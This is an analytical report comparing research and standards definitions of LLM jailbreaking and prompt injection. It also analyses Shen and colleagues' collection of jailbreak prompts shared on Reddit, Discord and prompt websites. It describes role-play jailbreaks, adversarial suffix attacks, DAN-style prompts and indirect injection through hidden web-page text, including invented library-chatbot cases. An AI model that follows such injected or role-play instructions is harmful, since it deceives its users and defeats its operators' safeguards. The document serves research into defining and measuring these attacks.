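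The definition depends on the attacker's purpose, so a failed attempt still counts as a jailbreak. It mentions harm only through the example of misuse. Vassilev and colleagues sort direct attacks by the attacker's goal, and they class extracting a system's hidden instructions as invasion of privacy. Kevin Liu's exploit against Bing, which Rao and colleagues call a jailbreak, would therefore fall under invasion of privacy instead. Vassilev and colleagues use a separate term, "fine-tuning circumvention", for altering a model to remove its refusals.

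They also distinguish two properties that the press had treated as one. An attack is "universal" if it works on a range of different requests, and "transferable" if it works on models other than the one it was found on. By these definitions, Alex Polyakov's "universal" jailbreak of 2023 was transferable.

MLCommons, an association that builds benchmarks for the AI industry, needed a definition for a test. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) introduce a draft of that test in *AILuminate Security*. They use "jailbreak" only for input from a user who means to get around safety constraints and obtain behaviour that the constraints would otherwise restrict. They say they are following a planned addition to ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, but the passage they quote is much broader. It covers getting a system to do anything "that its developers did not intend for it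 to do", which would include Rao and colleagues' Hindi translation. The wording could still change, because the addition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), is a draft amendment, and a standards catalogue lists the European version as unpublished, with a date in March 2027.

The benchmark itself uses another measure, the drop in a model's share of safe answers under attack. MLCommons explains that nobody can tell whether a jailbreak has succeeded without a standard set of prompts that models refuse. Because models don't reliably refuse every prompt in any set, testers put 1,200 prompts in twelve hazard categories to each text-only model, first plainly and then with jailbreak techniques applied, and subtract the second share of safe answers from the first. MLCommons calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". A model that answers safely 80% of the time normally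 and 60% under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points.

This avoids the problem with "normally". If a model answers a forbidden question that was asked plainly, its first score drops, and the failure isn't attributed to a jailbreak. The benchmark can't establish that a jailbreak caused any particular reply. In the first round, 35 of 39 text models earned a lower grade under attack, and the average safety score fell by about 20%. The judge was a language model, and MLCommons puts its rate of passing unsafe answers at 17.1% and its rate of flagging safe ones at 29.7%. MLCommons says such errors rule out high-stakes use for now.

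### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Several of these definitions mention prompt injection, but they differ on how it relates to jailbreaking. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way an application joins text from an untrusted source to instructions from someone with more authority, such as the developer. The injection is direct if the untrusted text comes from the user, and indirect if it comes from something the application reads, such as a web page or an email.

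In an indirect injection, the user is often the victim. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise their email, and one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, trying to get round restrictions set by the company that made the model.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog post about an earlier edition of NIST's report, Willison complained that NIST had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The objection fits his earlier distinction, in which an injection needs a third party's text. It is also supported by jailbreaks in which someone talks to a model directly, with no application or developer's instructions in between, and coaxes it out of a refusal. These involve no injection because the user's text hasn't been joined to anyone else's. Riedl's hidden white text, on the other hand,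 was an injection that involved no jailbreak.

The 2025 edition of NIST's report classes jailbreaks and direct prompt injections as kinds of direct prompting attack that can overlap, and no longer treats one as a type of the other. But in the chapter on defences, Vassilev and colleagues still write of using safety training to protect harmful capabilities from "direct prompt injection", although most such attacks would be "jailbreaks" by their own glossary.

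Other researchers never separated jailbreaking from prompt injection. Rao and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. They say "prompt injection" came first, in 2022 blog posts, and social media users later adopted "jailbreak" for the same phenomenon. Liu and colleagues describe jailbreaking as a process that uses prompt injection. Shen and colleagues list prompt injection among the strategies they found in jailbreak prompts. Goel and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, as NIST once did.

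The disagreement is partly about how broadly to define "prompt injection." The draft ISO wording covers any instruction whose contents make a system circumvent its limits, which makes every jailbreak a prompt injection. Willison's narrower definition seems more useful, because the two problems call for different remedies. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but an instruction to forward some emails is harmless in itself and becomes a problem only when it comes from someone who has no right to give it.

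### Six exchanges with a library's chatbot

An invented example shows the differences. Suppose a public library runs a chatbot about books. Its policy forbids giving away the endings of detective novels, which the library considers harmful to readers, and it also forbids horoscopes. Training has taught the chatbot to refuse to reveal endings, but nobody thought to train it to refuse horoscopes. It has also learned to refuse to swear, which the policy doesn't mention.

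A reader asks a chatbot who the murderer is in a novel, and it declines to say. The reader then pastes in a role-play prompt from a forum, which has a blank for the title and casts the chatbot as the detective summing up the case. The chatbot names the murderer. Someone else asks for a horoscope and gets one straight away. Another reader uses the same role-play prompt for a different novel, and the chatbot accuses a character who isn't in the book. A playwright who has failed to make the chatbot swear asks for a line for an angry sailor and gets a mild oath. A student asks for a summary of a review on a web page. The page contains hidden instructions for chatbots to recommend a particular bookshop, and the summary ends by recommending it.

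| Definition | Ending refused | Ending told in role play | Horoscope given at once | Wrong ending told in role play | Sailor's oath | Hidden advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes | No | The prompt, but not the answer | No | No |
| Rao and colleagues | No | Yes | Only if the user meant to defeat the rule | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
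| Shen and colleagues | No | Yes | No | The prompt, but not the answer | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | No | Yes | No | An attempt only | No | No |
| Vassilev and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goel and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | No |

All seven definitions count the role play that gave away the ending as a jailbreak, and none counts the plain refusal. None of the cases here would be a jailbreak if judged by Wired's two examples, since an ending is neither hateful nor illegal. The horoscope is an outright breach of the library's policy, but only Rao and colleagues' definition could include it, and only if the user was deliberately working against the library.

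The definitions are hardest to apply when the chatbot gives a wrong ending. Wei and colleagues don't require the answer to be accurate, and Rao and colleagues said the same about the Hindi example. Under the two standards documents, the reader's purpose is enough to make it a jailbreak. Xu and colleagues' judge should return "false" because the reader wanted the real murderer, though a judge without knowledge of the novel might accept the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues define a jailbreak prompt as a kind of text. The text here is the same one that worked on the first novel, so it remains a jailbreak prompt even when a particular answer gives nothing away.

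The sailor's oath gets past a refusal but breaks no policy and harms nobody. It counts as a jailbreak under the definitions of Wei and Vassilev and their colleagues, but not under those of Shen and Xu and their colleagues, which require harm. Liu and colleagues' definition excludes it because the playwright's request was a one-off with no blank to fill in. Under Rao and colleagues' definition, it depends on whether the library wanted its chatbot to refuse to swear, and under Goel and colleagues', on whether that refusal is a safety constraint. Only Rao and colleagues' definition covers the advertisement, since they allow the malicious text to come from anyone.

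### Forbidding the word "purple"

If people can't agree on what a jailbreak is, a company may struggle to say what its defences are meant to stop. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition* that this is the main problem. They divide any defence into two stages. The first is defining which outputs are unsafe, through written rules or examples the model learns from. The second is enforcing that definition by training the model, screening its inputs or checking its outputs.

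They write D* for the outputs that are unsafe and D̂ for the outputs that the defence treats as unsafe. The two sets are never quite the same, so an attacker can aim for unsafe outputs that the defence misses. Much of the research they cite used a very rough D̂. They point to four papers that counted an output as unsafe if it lacked phrases such as "I'm sorry". That test would also count a page of gibberish, or an answer that names the wrong murderer, as a jailbreak.

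To find out how much of the problem comes from enforcement, Kim and colleagues chose an unambiguous definition, under which an output is unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise. They wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as one about mixing red and blue, and trained three small open models never to use it. On ordinary test questions, the best version of each model avoided it every time. They then used software to search for strings of characters that would make the models use the word when added to a question. With these strings, the trained models produced "purple" at least 96.5% of the time.

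Further training against such strings worked perfectly until the researchers searched for new ones, which the three models resisted on fewer than 9% of questions. Three methods of screening or supplementing the input did little better against an attacker who knew about them, and the best result was 37.5%. Checking each finished answer and discarding it if it contains the word is a defence that can't fail on this problem.

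Kim and colleagues conclude that research should go into better definitions, because a good one makes output checking reliable and a bad one undermines every defence built on it. The second reason is hard to dispute, but defences can fail even with a good definition. In these experiments, training and input screening failed although the definition was flawless.

The first half depends on how unusual "purple" is as a test, because a few lines of code can tell whether a text contains a word. No such program exists for detecting useful help with a crime, so checking the output requires another model's judgement. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool these checking models too, and that the checking models may fail on the same inputs as the models they check. Kim and colleagues accept that output checking is not a complete solution and that dangerous content is hard to specify.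 They also set aside cases in which the same words are harmless in reply to one request and harmful in reply to another. OpenAI's ban on bulk campaign material is harder still to enforce this way, because no definition of unsafe text can cover who is asking or how often.

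## Which rules jailbreaks break: hateful content, illegal acts and the rest

Some of these definitions depend on a list of forbidden uses that OpenAI has rewritten several times. Under Shen and colleagues' definition, a prompt is a jailbreak prompt only if the answer violates the chatbot maker's usage policy. In the spring of 2023, that was the policy OpenAI had assembled in February. Its first three disallowed uses were illegal activity, child sexual abuse material, and hateful, harassing or violent content. Wired's two examples were the first and third items on a much longer list.

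### Thirteen forbidden scenarios

Shen and colleagues turned this list into test questions. They left out child sexual abuse and kept thirteen categories, which they call "forbidden scenarios" and describe in OpenAI's own words. OpenAI forbade them for quite different reasons.

With hate speech, the text itself is the violation. OpenAI's description covered content that promotes hatred based on identity, harasses or threatens an individual, or celebrates other people's suffering. Much of this is legal in the United States, where the First Amendment protects hateful opinions unless they amount to something like a genuine threat or incitement to imminent violence. Some of it is a crime in other countries, including Germany.

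Illegal activity, malware, fraud and physical harm are different because the danger comes from what someone does with the answer, such as following instructions for breaking into a computer. These categories only roughly match criminal law. OpenAI put plagiarism and academic dishonesty under fraud, and military work under physical harm, though none of these is normally a crime.

OpenAI also barred some lawful activities because it didn't want its models used for them. These included pornography, political campaigning, and tailored legal, financial or medical advice. Its explanation for the advice rules was that it had not trained its models for such work. (Practising law without a licence is an offence in many places, but asking a chatbot about your own will is not.)

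The other three scenarios mix legal and illegal conduct. For example, the privacy rule covered both the unlawful collection of personal records and facial recognition, which is often lawful.

The table gives the baseline rate for each scenario, which is the share of questions that three models answered when Shen and colleagues asked them without a jailbreak prompt.

| Kind of rule | Forbidden scenario | Examples of what OpenAI barred in 2023 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Dolly |
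|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Hate speech | Promoting hatred, harassment, glorifying violence | 13% | 24% | 89% |
| Help with crime or danger | Illegal activity | Any illegal use | 5% | 1% | 77% |
| Help with crime or danger | Malware | Code that damages or breaks into computers | 9% | 7% | 87% |
| Help with crime or danger | Fraud | Scams, spam, disinformation, academic dishonesty | 1% | 9% | 88% |
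| Help with crime or danger | Physical harm | Weapons, warfare, encouraging self-harm | 11% | 12% | 91% |
| Company choice | Pornography | Sexually arousing content, erotic chat | 77% | 79% | 91% |
| Company choice | Political lobbying | Bulk or targeted campaign material | 97% | 97% | 85% |
| Company choice | Legal opinion | Tailored advice without a qualified reviewer | 78% | 80% | 83% |
| Company choice | Financial advice | Tailored advice without a qualified reviewer | 80% | 80% | 86% |
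| Company choice | Health consultation | Diagnosis, treatment instructions | 60% | 47% | 67% |
| Mixed | Economic harm | Gambling, payday lending, automated credit decisions | 55% | 73% | 89% |
| Mixed | Privacy | Tracking people, facial recognition | 13% | 22% | 83% |
| Mixed | Government decisions | Policing, migration and asylum | 35% | 41% | 97% |

### What the models refused when asked directly

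GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT launched with, seldom answered questions about crime and nearly always answered questions about campaigning. GPT-4 did the same. Across the four scenarios about crime and danger, the average baseline answer rate was 6.5% for GPT-3.5 and 7.5% for GPT-4. Across the five that OpenAI barred by choice, it was 78% for GPT-3.5 and 77% for GPT-4.

Dolly, which the software company Databricks released in April 2023, helps to explain the gap. Databricks did not train it on human ratings of its answers, and it answered most questions in every scenario, including 88% of those about fraud. GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 1% of the fraud questions, and since it was the more capable model, this was hardly for lack of ability. It answered questions about campaigning, which it had apparently not learned to avoid, more often than Dolly did.

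Other companies' models showed a similar pattern. Google's PaLM 2 answered 13% of the illegal-activity questions and 99% of the lobbying questions. The researchers took the questions from OpenAI's policy, so "forbidden" here means forbidden by OpenAI. A campaign message from PaLM 2 would not break that policy, because it doesn't apply to Google's models.

These rates first appeared in August 2023, in the original version of Shen and colleagues' paper. The second version, from May 2024, gives identical baseline rates for the five models in both versions, probably because the researchers reused the original measurements rather than repeating the tests. The second version also tests later releases of GPT-3.5. The average baseline rate was 41.0% for the March 2023 model, 41.3% for June's and 41.6% for November's. Rates for individual scenarios may have changed in opposite directions, but on average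 the model did not become stricter over those eight months about plain questions that the policy forbade.

OpenAI's external filter hardly enforced these rules either. When Shen and colleagues ran the company's moderation tool over GPT-3.5's answers to the plain questions, the average rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points, and in eleven of the thirteen scenarios it didn't change. They point out in the first version of their paper that OpenAI had trained the tool mainly on sexual, hateful, harassing and violent material. It was therefore unlikely to flag sensible advice about pensions.

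### How far to trust the rates

Small differences between these rates mean little. Shen and colleagues wrote thirty questions for each scenario with GPT-4's help and put each question to the models five times. The published rates are consistent with 150 replies per scenario, in which case GPT-3.5's rate for fraud would represent a single reply. Another language model judged the replies, and it was right about 90% of the time on a sample the researchers labelled by hand. That much error could easily explain the difference between 5% and 1% on illegal activity, but not the difference between 5% and 97%.

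A bigger problem is that some of the questions don't test the rule they are based on. OpenAI's rule on government decisions was about authorities using its models for policing or asylum cases, but the sample question is how to forge identity papers, which is a crime. If other questions in that scenario were also requests for help with crimes, that could explain why GPT-3.5 answered only 35% of the scenario's questions and GPT-4 only 41%.

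The sample question for pornography asks about the most extreme adult content available online, which a chatbot can answer without writing anything explicit. OpenAI's moderation tool, which was built to catch sexual material, lowered the pornography rate by only two percentage points. The tool may have missed a lot of explicit material, but more likely most of the answers discussed adult content without being very explicit. The 77% rate therefore doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 would have written pornography for three out of four users.

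The lobbying questions match their rule better. In the sample question, a user wants help analysing voter profiles to create campaign messages that will win those voters' support. OpenAI expressly barred campaign material targeted at particular groups. The targeting is clear from the question, so a lack of context doesn't explain the answers. OpenAI could have trained its models to refuse such requests and evidently had not. The researchers had asked GPT-4 for questions the policy barred it from answering, and it then answered 97% of the lobbying questions it had supplied.

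### Rules with nothing to jailbreak

OpenAI had a rule against campaigning, but ChatGPT almost never refused questions that broke it. Someone who put a DAN prompt before a question about campaign emails in 2023 got an answer that broke the rule, and would almost certainly have got such an answer without DAN.

Shen and colleagues describe political lobbying as the scenario most vulnerable to jailbreaking, followed by legal opinion and pornography. They rank scenarios by how often models answered with a jailbreak prompt attached, but most of the models usually answered questions in these three scenarios even without one. For GPT-3.5, the average jailbreak prompt lowered how often the model answered lobbying questions, from 97% to 90%. The ranking therefore mostly shows which rules the companies had not taught their models to follow.

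The middling rates are harder to interpret. GPT-4 answered 47% of the health questions, but the published average could arise in two ways. GPT-4 may have consistently answered about half the questions and refused the rest, in which case a jailbreak prompt could make a difference on the ones it refused. Or it may have answered each question about half the time, in which case the user could get an answer without a jailbreak by asking again.

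The rates suggest that Wired's description was closer to how the models behaved than to OpenAI's written policy, which it summarizes poorly. Hateful content and illegal acts are very nearly the areas in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually refused, but they cover perhaps half of the thirteen scenarios. A reporter who learned the rules by typing questions into ChatGPT would have found roughly Wired's two examples, and could not have discovered that OpenAI also forbade payday lending.

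### The list in 2026

OpenAI's current policy no longer has a category for hateful content. It bars threats, harassment, defamation and "hate-based violence", but a demeaning paragraph about an ethnic group, addressed to nobody in particular, doesn't clearly fall under any of them. ChatGPT shouldn't necessarily write one on request, though, because a separate document, the Model Spec, covers what the model should say. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to follow instructions unless they fall into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer partial answer. A request can therefore be acceptable under one document and not the other.

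OpenAI's rule on professional advice has narrowed since 2023. One of Shen and colleagues' questions is how to arrange a will to reduce inheritance tax in the user's own situation. In 2023, an answer counted as tailored legal advice without a qualified reviewer, which OpenAI did not allow. The current rule is aimed at people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others, so someone asking about their own will doesn't appear to break it.

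An earlier rewording of the advice rule, in October 2025, caused some confusion. Moylan and Chestler (2025) wrote in *Next Steps For Orgs. Amid Updated OpenAI Usage Policies*, published by the legal news service Law360, that OpenAI had significantly updated its policies, clarifying that its tools were no substitute for professional advice. But Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, wrote that the model's behaviour "remains unchanged", according to remio's *Decoding the New OpenAI Policy*. Anyone who used the policy to define a jailbreak might have had to change their definition that month, although ChatGPT was giving the same answers as before.

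The campaigning rule, by contrast, has become broader. In 2023 OpenAI focused on high-volume or targeted campaign material and on products built for campaigns. Its list now bars political campaigning and lobbying without those limits. Read literally, it forbids a volunteer's single leaflet, which the 2023 wording probably allowed.

OpenAI prohibited military work in 2023. It now permits national security uses that it has reviewed and approved, so whether such a request breaks the rules depends on who makes it. OpenAI still bars gambling for real money but no longer mentions payday lending or multi-level marketing by name.

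Some of the newer rules concern OpenAI's relations with researchers and competitors. The policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing", whereas in 2023 a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models. It also forbids bypassing safeguards to extract a model's protected reasoning, and restricts the use of OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them. OpenAI says it worries that a rival model could acquire the capabilities without the safeguards, but it also has an obvious commercial interest in the rule. A jailbreak that broke only this rule might produce nothing hateful or criminal.

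MLCommons, whose security benchmark measures how much less safely models answer under attack, has a list of twelve hazard categories intended for the whole industry. They include hate, violent and non-violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons capable of mass casualties, self-harm and privacy. They also include defamation and intellectual property, which were not among Shen and colleagues' scenarios but are in OpenAI's current policy. Sexual content and specialised advice are categories too, but MLCommons treats them as hazards that depend on the context. Political campaigning has no category of its own, so a prompt that got a model to write a campaign speech would break OpenAI's rules without falling under any of MLCommons' hazards.

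### Erotica, allowed and refused

OpenAI's position on adult content has changed more than once. The 2023 policy barred material meant to arouse people sexually, with exceptions for sex education and wellness. In February 2025 the company relaxed its Model Spec, and the new guidelines permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts, according to Fortune (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists erotica and gore as "sensitive" content, a separate class from prohibited content. Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* quotes the Model Spec as saying that only sexual content involving minors was prohibited.

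That October, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. But in March 2026 it put the plan on hold indefinitely, as AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported. Staff had asked whether such a product suited the company's mission, and investors thought the risk to its reputation outweighed the likely revenue. By September ChatGPT was still restricting erotic requests and the feature had no release date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper.

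OpenAI's current usage policy does not ban pornography involving consenting adults. It bars sexual violence, intimate content made without consent, and anything that sexualises children. Users have noticed that the model refuses content the policy allows, and one thread on OpenAI's forum is titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. In 2023 the reverse was true of campaign messages, which the model wrote even though the policy banned them.

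An erotic story obtained through role play would have violated OpenAI's content rules in 2023. In 2026, the same story, about adults and for an adult, breaks no content rule named in the usage policy. But a user who gets around ChatGPT's refusal to write it still breaks the rule against circumventing safeguards. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the prompt is a jailbreak in both years if the model's training caused the refusal. Under Shen and colleagues' definition, it is hard to say what harm the story does in either year, and in 2026 getting around the refusal may be the only violation.

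The user's age now matters as well. The policy forbids exposing minors to sexual content, and *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a stricter version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language. The company estimates age partly from how people use the chatbot, so an adult mistaken for a teenager could be refused a love scene that the ordinary version would write.

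## Where the prompts were shared, and by whom

Researchers who collected jailbreak prompts in 2023 mostly took texts that people had already posted online as jailbreaks, and seldom checked each one against OpenAI's policy. Shen and colleagues built the main collection this way. They gathered 15,140 prompts that users posted between December 2022 and December 2023, and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreak prompts. They also counted the people posting, whose numbers reporters had described only in general terms.

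The prompts came from fourteen sources: three forums on Reddit, six servers on Discord, three websites, and two datasets that other people had compiled. Reddit is a public discussion site whose forums have names beginning with "r/". Discord is a chat service divided into servers, which people join through an invitation link. To find servers, the researchers searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", looked through the twenty with the most members, and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts.

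### How a prompt came to count

The rule varied by source, but it nearly always depended on what a user had called the prompt. The table gives the number of jailbreak prompts in the paper's first version, which covers the period up to early May 2023, and in its final version.

| Source | What made a prompt count as a jailbreak | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPT | A "jailbreak" or "bypass" tag | 108 | 176 |
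| r/ChatGPTPromptGenius | A "jailbreak" or "bypass" tag | 24 | 24 |
| r/ChatGPTJailbreak | Being posted there | 73 | 225 |
| Six Discord servers | Tags such as "jailbreak" or "bypass" | 295 | 469 |
| AIPRM | The word "jailbreak" in the title, description or text | 20 | 25 |
| FlowGPT | A "jailbreak" tag | 66 | 405 |
| Jailbreak Chat | Being posted there | 78 | 79 |
| Two existing datasets | The judgement of two of the researchers | 2 | 2 |
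| Total | | 666 | 1,405 |

AIPRM is a browser extension that offers ready-made prompts. FlowGPT is a website where people publish and tag their own prompts. Jailbreak Chat was Alex Albert's site.

In the first version, Shen and colleagues conceded that the attack was too new to have a strict definition, and that users' tags might have let in prompts that weren't jailbreaks. As a check, three people separately labelled 200 prompts from the jailbreak pile and 200 from the ordinary pile. The researchers measured their agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for luck:

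κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often two labellers agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These labellers had a kappa of 0.925. If they used the two labels about equally often, two labellers would agree about half the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.925 would mean they agreed on about 96% of the prompts.

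People could therefore recognise a jailbreak prompt without a definition. It probably helped that many of the prompts are blatant, with line after line about a character who doesn't have to follow OpenAI's rules.

But kappa only measures whether the labellers agreed with one another, and the researchers don't report how often they agreed with the users' tags. Checking 400 prompts also can't remove the mistakes from the rest. Both versions of the paper report the same kappa, although the collection more than doubled in between, so the labellers may never have seen any of the later prompts.

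A prompt also didn't have to work to count. Shen and colleagues' own definition has four conditions (design, bypass, harm and a policy violation), and a user's tag is good evidence only of design.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reused part of the collection in *JailbreaksOverTime* to test software that detects jailbreaks. They called the collection's labels inaccurate and redid them by hand. They used a narrower standard, wanting only prompts that work with many different questions, so the two teams could have labeled the same prompt differently without either misreading it.

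Jailbreak prompts make up 9% of the collection, but that share depends on the mix of sources and doesn't show how common jailbreaks were among all the prompts people shared or typed into ChatGPT. AIPRM and FlowGPT supplied 84% of the prompts, and fewer than 1% of AIPRM's and about 5% of FlowGPT's were jailbreaks. On r/ChatGPT, which had more than 160,000 posts, the researchers took only prompts with the right tags, so every prompt from that forum counts as a jailbreak.

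### 803 accounts

Shen and colleagues traced the prompts to 7,308 user accounts, 803 of which had posted at least one jailbreak prompt. Most of these (632 accounts, or 79%) did so only once. The researchers concluded that amateurs rather than professionals did most of the sharing, and noticed that commenters often discussed whether the prompt worked.

This is probably right, although posting once says little about a person's skill. A professional security tester might post one prompt and never come back. Better support comes from how little the activity demanded. Someone who jailbreaks a phone has to understand its software, while the writer of a jailbreak prompt, as Shen and colleagues pointed out, needs no special knowledge of the model. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) later found that real jailbreak attempts were not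 significantly more complex than ordinary conversations with chatbots. (A simple text can still take a lot of trial and error to find.)

A small group of 28 accounts did much more, posting jailbreak prompts for over 100 days and sharing nine each on average. Together they posted about 250 prompts, nearly a fifth of those that the researchers could attribute to an account. The most active was a Discord account that shared 36 prompts on three servers between February and October 2023, and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. On a Discord server called Spreadsheet Warriors, three accounts posted 61 prompts, all of which counted as jailbreaks.

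The 803 are accounts rather than individual people, so someone who posted on both Reddit and Discord would count twice. People also sometimes posted prompts that others had written. Rachel Metz reported that Albert filled Jailbreak Chat partly with prompts he had seen on Reddit and other forums. The researchers had no account data for Jailbreak Chat, so the 803 don't include people who contributed only there.

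Metz described the jailbreakers as anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors. Shen and colleagues deliberately did not try to identify anyone, so their data can't be used to confirm this.

In 2023 r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but the researchers found only 183 accounts that had posted a jailbreak prompt there, or fewer than one member in seventy. The rest may have copied prompts, commented on them or read them. The 200,000 subscribers CNBC reported in February 2023 can't have been this forum's, because it was far too small at the time.

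### From the forums to the websites

Jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord. Shen and colleagues found that the prompts reached the websites 23 days later on average. The earliest prompt they found in the DAN family was posted on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared in other Reddit forums or on Discord about a month later.

These dates show when a prompt first appeared in the collection, so the prompt may be older. The Washington Post reported that the original DAN prompt appeared on a general ChatGPT forum, probably r/ChatGPT, but the earliest r/ChatGPT prompt in the collection dates from February. The collection has fewer than ten jailbreak prompts from December 2022, though Willison was already describing the game that month. Some early jailbreaks circulated on Twitter as screenshots, but the collection's only Twitter material is part of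 a dataset of 50 prompts that software had read from images, and none of those 50 counted as a jailbreak.

Most prompts were not shared widely. Shen and colleagues sorted the 1,405 into 131 families with similar wording, and about nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, a small family appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days.

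The researchers suggest that people repost prompts that work, while the others soon disappear. This is plausible, but family size also explains part of the difference, since a family of forty prompts has more chances than a family of three to appear somewhere new.

They call the families of prompts "communities", a term from the mathematics of networks. The prompts came from fourteen sources, two of which were datasets, but *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites them as identifying 131 jailbreak communities across platforms such as Reddit and Discord, which sounds like 131 groups of people.

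The researchers found some Discord users asking others not to repost prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. A family of prompts called Anarchy, which began on Discord in April 2023, took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

### Two accounts of where sharing moved

In the August 2023 version of their paper, Shen and colleagues reported that jailbreak prompts were increasingly coming from private platforms, meaning Discord, and warned that watching public sites might no longer be enough. In the final version, from May 2024, they instead reported a shift to websites that collect prompts. Reddit and Discord together had supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreak prompts through August 2023, but from September the websites supplied more than 75%.

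The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is about where new families of prompts started and the second is about how many prompts each kind of platform contributed. The grouping of platforms also changed. In the first version, Discord was the private alternative to Reddit, but the second version grouped them together as older online communities and contrasted them with the websites.

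The evidence for the first migration was thin and rested largely on three prompt families, including Anarchy, that circulated mainly on Discord. The first version described Anarchy prompts as available only on Discord, but the researchers had first seen one on 3 April and stopped collecting about a month later. According to the final version's figures, the family reached the websites in late July and Reddit in late August, so the users who wanted to keep it quiet had delayed its spread by a few months.

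The "private" servers were also not fully private, since the researchers had found them through a public directory. Groups that wanted to stay hidden would not have listed themselves there, so the collection can't show how much sharing went on in them.

There is more data on the second migration, which was essentially a move to one website, FlowGPT. The final version of the dataset has 739 more jailbreak prompts than the first, and 339 of them came from FlowGPT. Only five came from AIPRM and one from Jailbreak Chat. Reddit and Discord also kept growing, adding 220 and 174 prompts respectively.

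The researchers were also still using the fourteen sources they had chosen in the spring of 2023. Three of the six Discord servers yielded no jailbreak prompts after September. If members of those servers had moved to a newer one, the researchers would have missed them, and FlowGPT's share would have risen even if nobody had moved to FlowGPT. The Reddit data stop at the end of November, so the websites' share for December excludes Reddit.

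Still, FlowGPT did grow, and Shen and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation. Users there had begun to package jailbreak prompts with models and publish them as ready-made services, which were advertised on Reddit and Discord. Someone who opens such a chatbot doesn't have to copy a jailbreak prompt or even see one. These users are very different from the prompt designers Wired described, although somebody still had to design the packaged prompt.

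FlowGPT also asked people which model their prompt was for. About 90% of its jailbreak prompts were for GPT-3.5, and fewer than 3% were for the newer GPT-4.

### Shared prompts and used prompts

Shen and colleagues counted how often people posted prompts, not how often they used them. A prompt posted once counts once, whether ten thousand people copied it or nobody tried it. Their method also leaves out jailbreaks that nobody turned into a prompt for others to copy, such as the conversation in which Willison got his list of crimes.

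Votes on Jailbreak Chat are the nearest thing to a measure of how much the prompts were used. Metz reported that visitors could submit prompts, try other people's, and vote them up or down according to how well they worked. Piet and colleagues add that the site briefly vetted new submissions and listed prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. On 9 June 2023, the top prompt was "Dev Mode v2", which was written as if it switched ChatGPT into a special testing mode.

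Piet and colleagues used these votes to simulate ten months of jailbreak attempts. For each day with data, they drew prompts at random from the site, with each prompt's chance proportional to its net votes. Their dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023 is therefore partly an estimate of what people were trying. The votes are more useful because voters could change their minds when a prompt stopped working. But nobody knows which questions the voters had asked, and a prompt at the top of the list would have attracted more visitors, and more votes, because of its position.

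Liu and colleagues took all 78 prompts in their collection from Albert's site, so one student's choices helped determine what academics first studied as jailbreaking.

### What became of the sites

Jailbreak Chat is no longer maintained but survives in copies saved by the Internet Archive. Shen and colleagues write that it stopped updating after May 2023, while Piet and colleagues say it was maintained until 2024. Both could be right if the site still let users vote after it stopped adding prompts.

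By February 2024, FlowGPT had become a business, with a $10 million investment led by the venture capital firm Goodwater Capital. SiliconANGLE's *AI app startup FlowGPT raises $10M in funding* (2024) described it as a consumer platform for sharing AI apps. Shen and colleagues had by then found more jailbreak prompts on FlowGPT than in any of their other sources. They reported their concerns to FlowGPT's security team, which began an investigation.

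Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025, when it had more than 229,000 members, about seventeen times as many as in 2023. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported that the notice on the closed forum cited Reddit's Rule 8, which usually covers interfering with the normal use of the site. The notice did not explain how sharing prompts for another company's chatbot interfered with Reddit. One user complained that Reddit had given no warning, and some users speculated that the ban had to do with Reddit's deals to supply data to AI companies.

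PiunikaWeb saw the ban as part of a coordinated effort by the big platforms. Its main evidence was that the ban came shortly before 15 January 2026, when terms forbidding jailbreaking took effect on the social network X. X's clause covers overriding safety controls, so it does not necessarily stop people from posting prompts for other companies' chatbots.

### Counts since 2023

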